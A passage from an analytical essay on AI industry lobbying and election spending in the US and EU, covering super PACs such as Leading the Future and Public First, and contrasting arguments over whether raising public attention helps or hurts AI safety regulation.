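Counts of lobbyists are even less precise. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, up nearly 170% in three years. A hospital's lobbyist who mentioned AI in one filing counts as much as someone who works on nothing else. The full report, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), also includes anyone who lobbied on data centres or autonomous vehicles. A New York Times count with similarly broad keywords found that 11% of lobbyists worked on AI in 2023. Fergus Argyll,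 on the forum LessWrong, found that figure hard to believe.

Corporations and their trade groups hired 85% of the people who lobbied on AI in 2023, according to Public Citizen figures in Common Dreams. The number lobbying the White House on AI nearly tripled that year, from 323 in the first quarter to 921 in the fourth. American disclosure forms list the agencies lobbyists contacted but not the individual officials, so nobody can use them to count meetings.

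Nvidia got much of what it wanted in late 2025. Bloomberg Government reported that the Trump administration let the company sell AI chips to China and that Congress dropped limits on such sales from a defence bill. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had direct access to Trump, which spending totals do not measure.

### Meetings in Brussels

European records show more about lobbyists' access to policymakers. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies declared 146 meetings with the European Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025. AI rules were often on the agenda. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

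Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* reports that large technology companies declared spending €73 million a year on lobbying in 2026, ahead of banks at €66.7 million and energy companies at €52 million. Energy companies' budgets had grown slightly faster since 2020, by 63% compared with nearly 60% for technology. The €73 million covers only companies that spend more than €1 million each, while Digital Watch gives €151 million for the whole technology sector in an earlier year. Both figures depend on what companies choose to declare. Freund (2026), on the website of a member of the European Parliament, points out that registration is not legally mandatory and that there are no effective sanctions for poor data.

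Campaigners say this lobbying produced the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package that included the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package with companies' positions article by article and found many matches, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026). The matches show that companies got things they had asked for, but to show that lobbying was the reason, the campaigners would also need to count the demands the Commission refused and rule out its own explanation that the technical standards were late.

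### Election money on both sides

AI companies, investors and executives gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on such donations. Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table compares the two main networks, using the *Leading the Future* and *Public First* pages of the writer Molly White's Citation Needed tracker.

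| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors ($50 million); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($20 million, to the parent nonprofit); Anthropic's chief executive and staff ($3.2 million) |
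| Recorded spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The Public First figures predate the election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the tracker's total for all AI super PACs after the election was $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

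Election records show that by late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups that favoured lighter rules $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First's parent organisation says it has raised about as much as its rival, Leading the Future, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), but many of its donors are secret, so outsiders can't check who pays for it. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

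The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on the most capable AI models. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in November to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". A week before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

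Both networks can still claim high win rates. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website reports that 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had backed in completed primaries won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that such figures mean little because a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

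Donations to safe candidates may still buy goodwill, and legislators who fear a well-funded opponent may change their votes without the group spending anything against them. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and in 2025 Congress passed a major law that the crypto industry wanted. Leading the Future has no comparable success. Congress has repeatedly refused to override state AI laws, though it hasn't passed strict federal rules either. If a lobbyist persuades a committee chair not to schedule a bill, there may be no record of why, so the available evidence probably understates this kind of influence.

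Spending by industry-backed groups also made AI more visible to voters, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed. Bores said that the money spent on his race "really served to elevate the issue". In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then, Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from employees.

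### Why governments want speed

Many governments have their own reasons to want AI to spread quickly. This makes it harder to blame lobbying for the delay than if they had started out wanting strict rules.

Economic growth is the most obvious reason for politicians to want faster AI adoption. Rachel Reeves, Britain's chancellor, wants the country to have the fastest adoption in the G7, according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*. The column calls this understandable for a government with a stagnant economy, but out of touch with the many voters who think AI is moving too quickly. It also argues that even if two countries end up with the same technology, the one that adopts it faster than workers can change jobs may do permanent damage on the way.

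Investment gives politicians something to announce. In January 2025, Trump appeared with Altman and the head of SoftBank to promote a $100 billion venture in AI infrastructure. A politician can take credit for a new data centre within one term, but a safety rule is harder to take credit for because nobody can point to the accidents it prevented.

Military rivalry makes officials reluctant to slow down American companies. It can't be their only motive, because a government that cared only about staying ahead of China would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell chips there. Supporters reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology.

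Governments also depend on a few AI suppliers, because no public agency builds models as capable as those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The military wants to use these models. In 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government's dependence on suppliers also did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department's June order against two of its models.

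These motives make it hard to tell what companies' money changed. The Campaign Legal Center treats industry donations to Trump's inauguration as an investment with clear "returns" in policy. But in July 2024, months before the inauguration, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order. This suggests that the inauguration donors would probably have got the repeal without donating. Some technology investors were already backing Trump by July, though, so money could still have had an effect.

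### Whether companies' lobbying matches their words

The Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry with "Big Oil", which also spent heavily for decades to shape policy. Both industries have more money than their critics and gain from delay. Unlike oil companies, AI companies are publicly divided, and some have warned of the danger themselves and asked governments for rules.

A company can call for regulation without committing itself to any particular rule, so its response to a specific bill is better evidence of what it wants. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 to require licenses for the most capable models. Yet OpenAI had told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to a document that *Time* magazine published. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that Congress should make such rules. A company can sincerely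 prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, but if state bills fail and Congress passes nothing, no such rules exist. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the $25 million personally, but it went to a network that campaigned against a supporter of stricter rules.

Anthropic's record matches its statements more closely, but not completely. It asked for SB 1047 to be weakened so that the state could not act before harm occurred, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53, and it has funded a group that campaigns for regulation, on the condition that its money not go to elections, according to Sledge. The tracker cites critics who suspect that Anthropic wants rules that suit its own business. Its support for SB 53 can't settle this, because it already published safety plans of the kind the law requires. A company may support a rule only while the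 rule is lenient, as with Europe's carbon market. A fair test would be whether Anthropic supports a rule that would seriously hurt its business, such as the limits on how fast AI abilities grow that the draft SAFE AI Act would allow.

Spending totals don't show who gains from attention or from delay, because they combine lobbying for stricter rules with lobbying against them. Anthropic might have tripled its lobbying budget to oppose regulation, to support it, or to win government contracts.

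### The case against raising attention

Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that public attention often hurts people who want AI rules, even if companies gain from voters' inattention.

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that AI's effects are hard to see. Its benefits spread thinly through the economy, and some of its worst risks may give little warning. Once AI becomes a major political issue, voters will therefore blame it for all sorts of troubles, and politicians will fit it into arguments they already make. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has long attacked corporations and now attacks AI companies. Support for a policy then depends more on the public mood than on the policy's merits. If unemployment rose for reasons unrelated to AI, Congress might pass a badly designed tax on AI use, and support for the tax could disappear when the economy recovered.

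Leicht accepts that some policies need public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution for workers who lose their jobs, which Congress would never agree to quietly. Public attention is also effective at blocking policies. Country musicians in Nashville and people who fear human extinction could both oppose the ban on state AI laws without agreeing on anything else, but such a coalition has trouble writing a law. For policies in which a small mistake could defeat the purpose, such as safety rules for the most capable models or a treaty, Leicht advises specialists to compromise before voters take an interest. For issues that will become prominent anyway, Leicht advises them to prepare good proposals early.

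One objection is that this keeps the public out of a decision that affects everyone. Leicht admits this is troubling, but replies that elected officials are entitled to try a solution first and let voters judge the result.

The objection that industry won't compromise is harder to answer. Leicht calls it rational for campaigners to seek publicity if companies oppose everything, and warns companies that doing so would gain them a few months without rules but lead to much harsher ones later. The race against Bores suggests that part of the industry did not take this advice. Quiet negotiation also favors those who already have access. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business gets its way most often on issues that voters ignore, and industry's share of Commission meetings, 84 of 97, is a large advantage. Leicht replies that supporters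 of AI safety are well funded and well connected, unlike the small groups that once fought tobacco companies, but this is more convincing for Washington than for Brussels.

### The case for building political will

The head of a think tank that briefs governments on AI argued nearly the opposite in a 2026 forum essay. According to the essay, useful measures already exist, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and requiring companies to report incidents, but few people in power believe the danger is serious enough to justify imposing them. The author estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they encountered at international meetings had never had a conversation about losing control of AI. By the essay's count, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI.

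The essay recommends repeated meetings with the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs matter most, because one short meeting changes little. It estimates that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate and recommends at least as many advocates as researchers. According to the essay, an accident probably won't persuade people either. After Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers' advisers took hacking more seriously but still asked whether the rest was hype.

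This is rare first-hand evidence from meetings that leave no public record, but it is one person's recollection. The author runs an organisation that would gain if donors agreed, and openly admits this conflict of interest. The essay's other evidence is ambiguous. Fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to the UN's dialogue on AI mentioned a threat to human existence, and about 7% raised loss of control. But the author describes worried organisations that left the subject out to avoid putting officials off, so its absence from a submission doesn't prove that the organisation was unaware of the risk.

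Officials may also have heard the argument and rejected it. The policy analyst Dean Ball left the Delhi summit with the impression that people in global policy circles considered talk of very powerful AI slightly discrediting. If officials usually reject the argument for that reason, more briefings would help little. The essay argues in response that such people distrust American companies and might listen to someone independent of those companies. Another objection is that alarm without a clear proposal can backfire, for instance by persuading a government to build the technology first. The author agrees in part but thinks enough proposals are now ready.

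### Evidence that would decide between them

The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Private briefings for a few hundred officials would meet the forum essay's aims without creating the mass politics that Leicht fears. The positions conflict over public campaigns and over whether to talk openly about extinction. The essay supports talking openly about it, even though such messages did badly when researchers tested them on the public.

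Events in 2026 gave each side some support. Bills that had cleared House committees stalled because they got no floor time. This supports the forum essay, since leaders who believed the danger was serious would probably have found the time. But the FRONTIER Act lost its Republican backer as AI became more prominent, while California had passed SB 53 without a new wave of alarm. Both fit Leicht's argument, although the Democrats' election victory may explain the loss of the Republican backer.

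Researchers could test the forum essay's main claim by interviewing officials who have done nothing about advanced AI and asking whether they had heard the case and what they thought of it. They could also assign briefings at random, as Zelizer did in a state legislature, and record who later sponsored or amended a bill. Testing Leicht's claim would take longer, because researchers would have to follow laws written during periods of low and high public attention to see which survived a change of government and still applied to current models. The next Congress could provide an early test. Leicht's prediction would look too pessimistic if Congress passed something like the SAFE AI Act with its technical provisions intact while voters were paying attention, but it would look right if the bill turned into a law about electricity prices.
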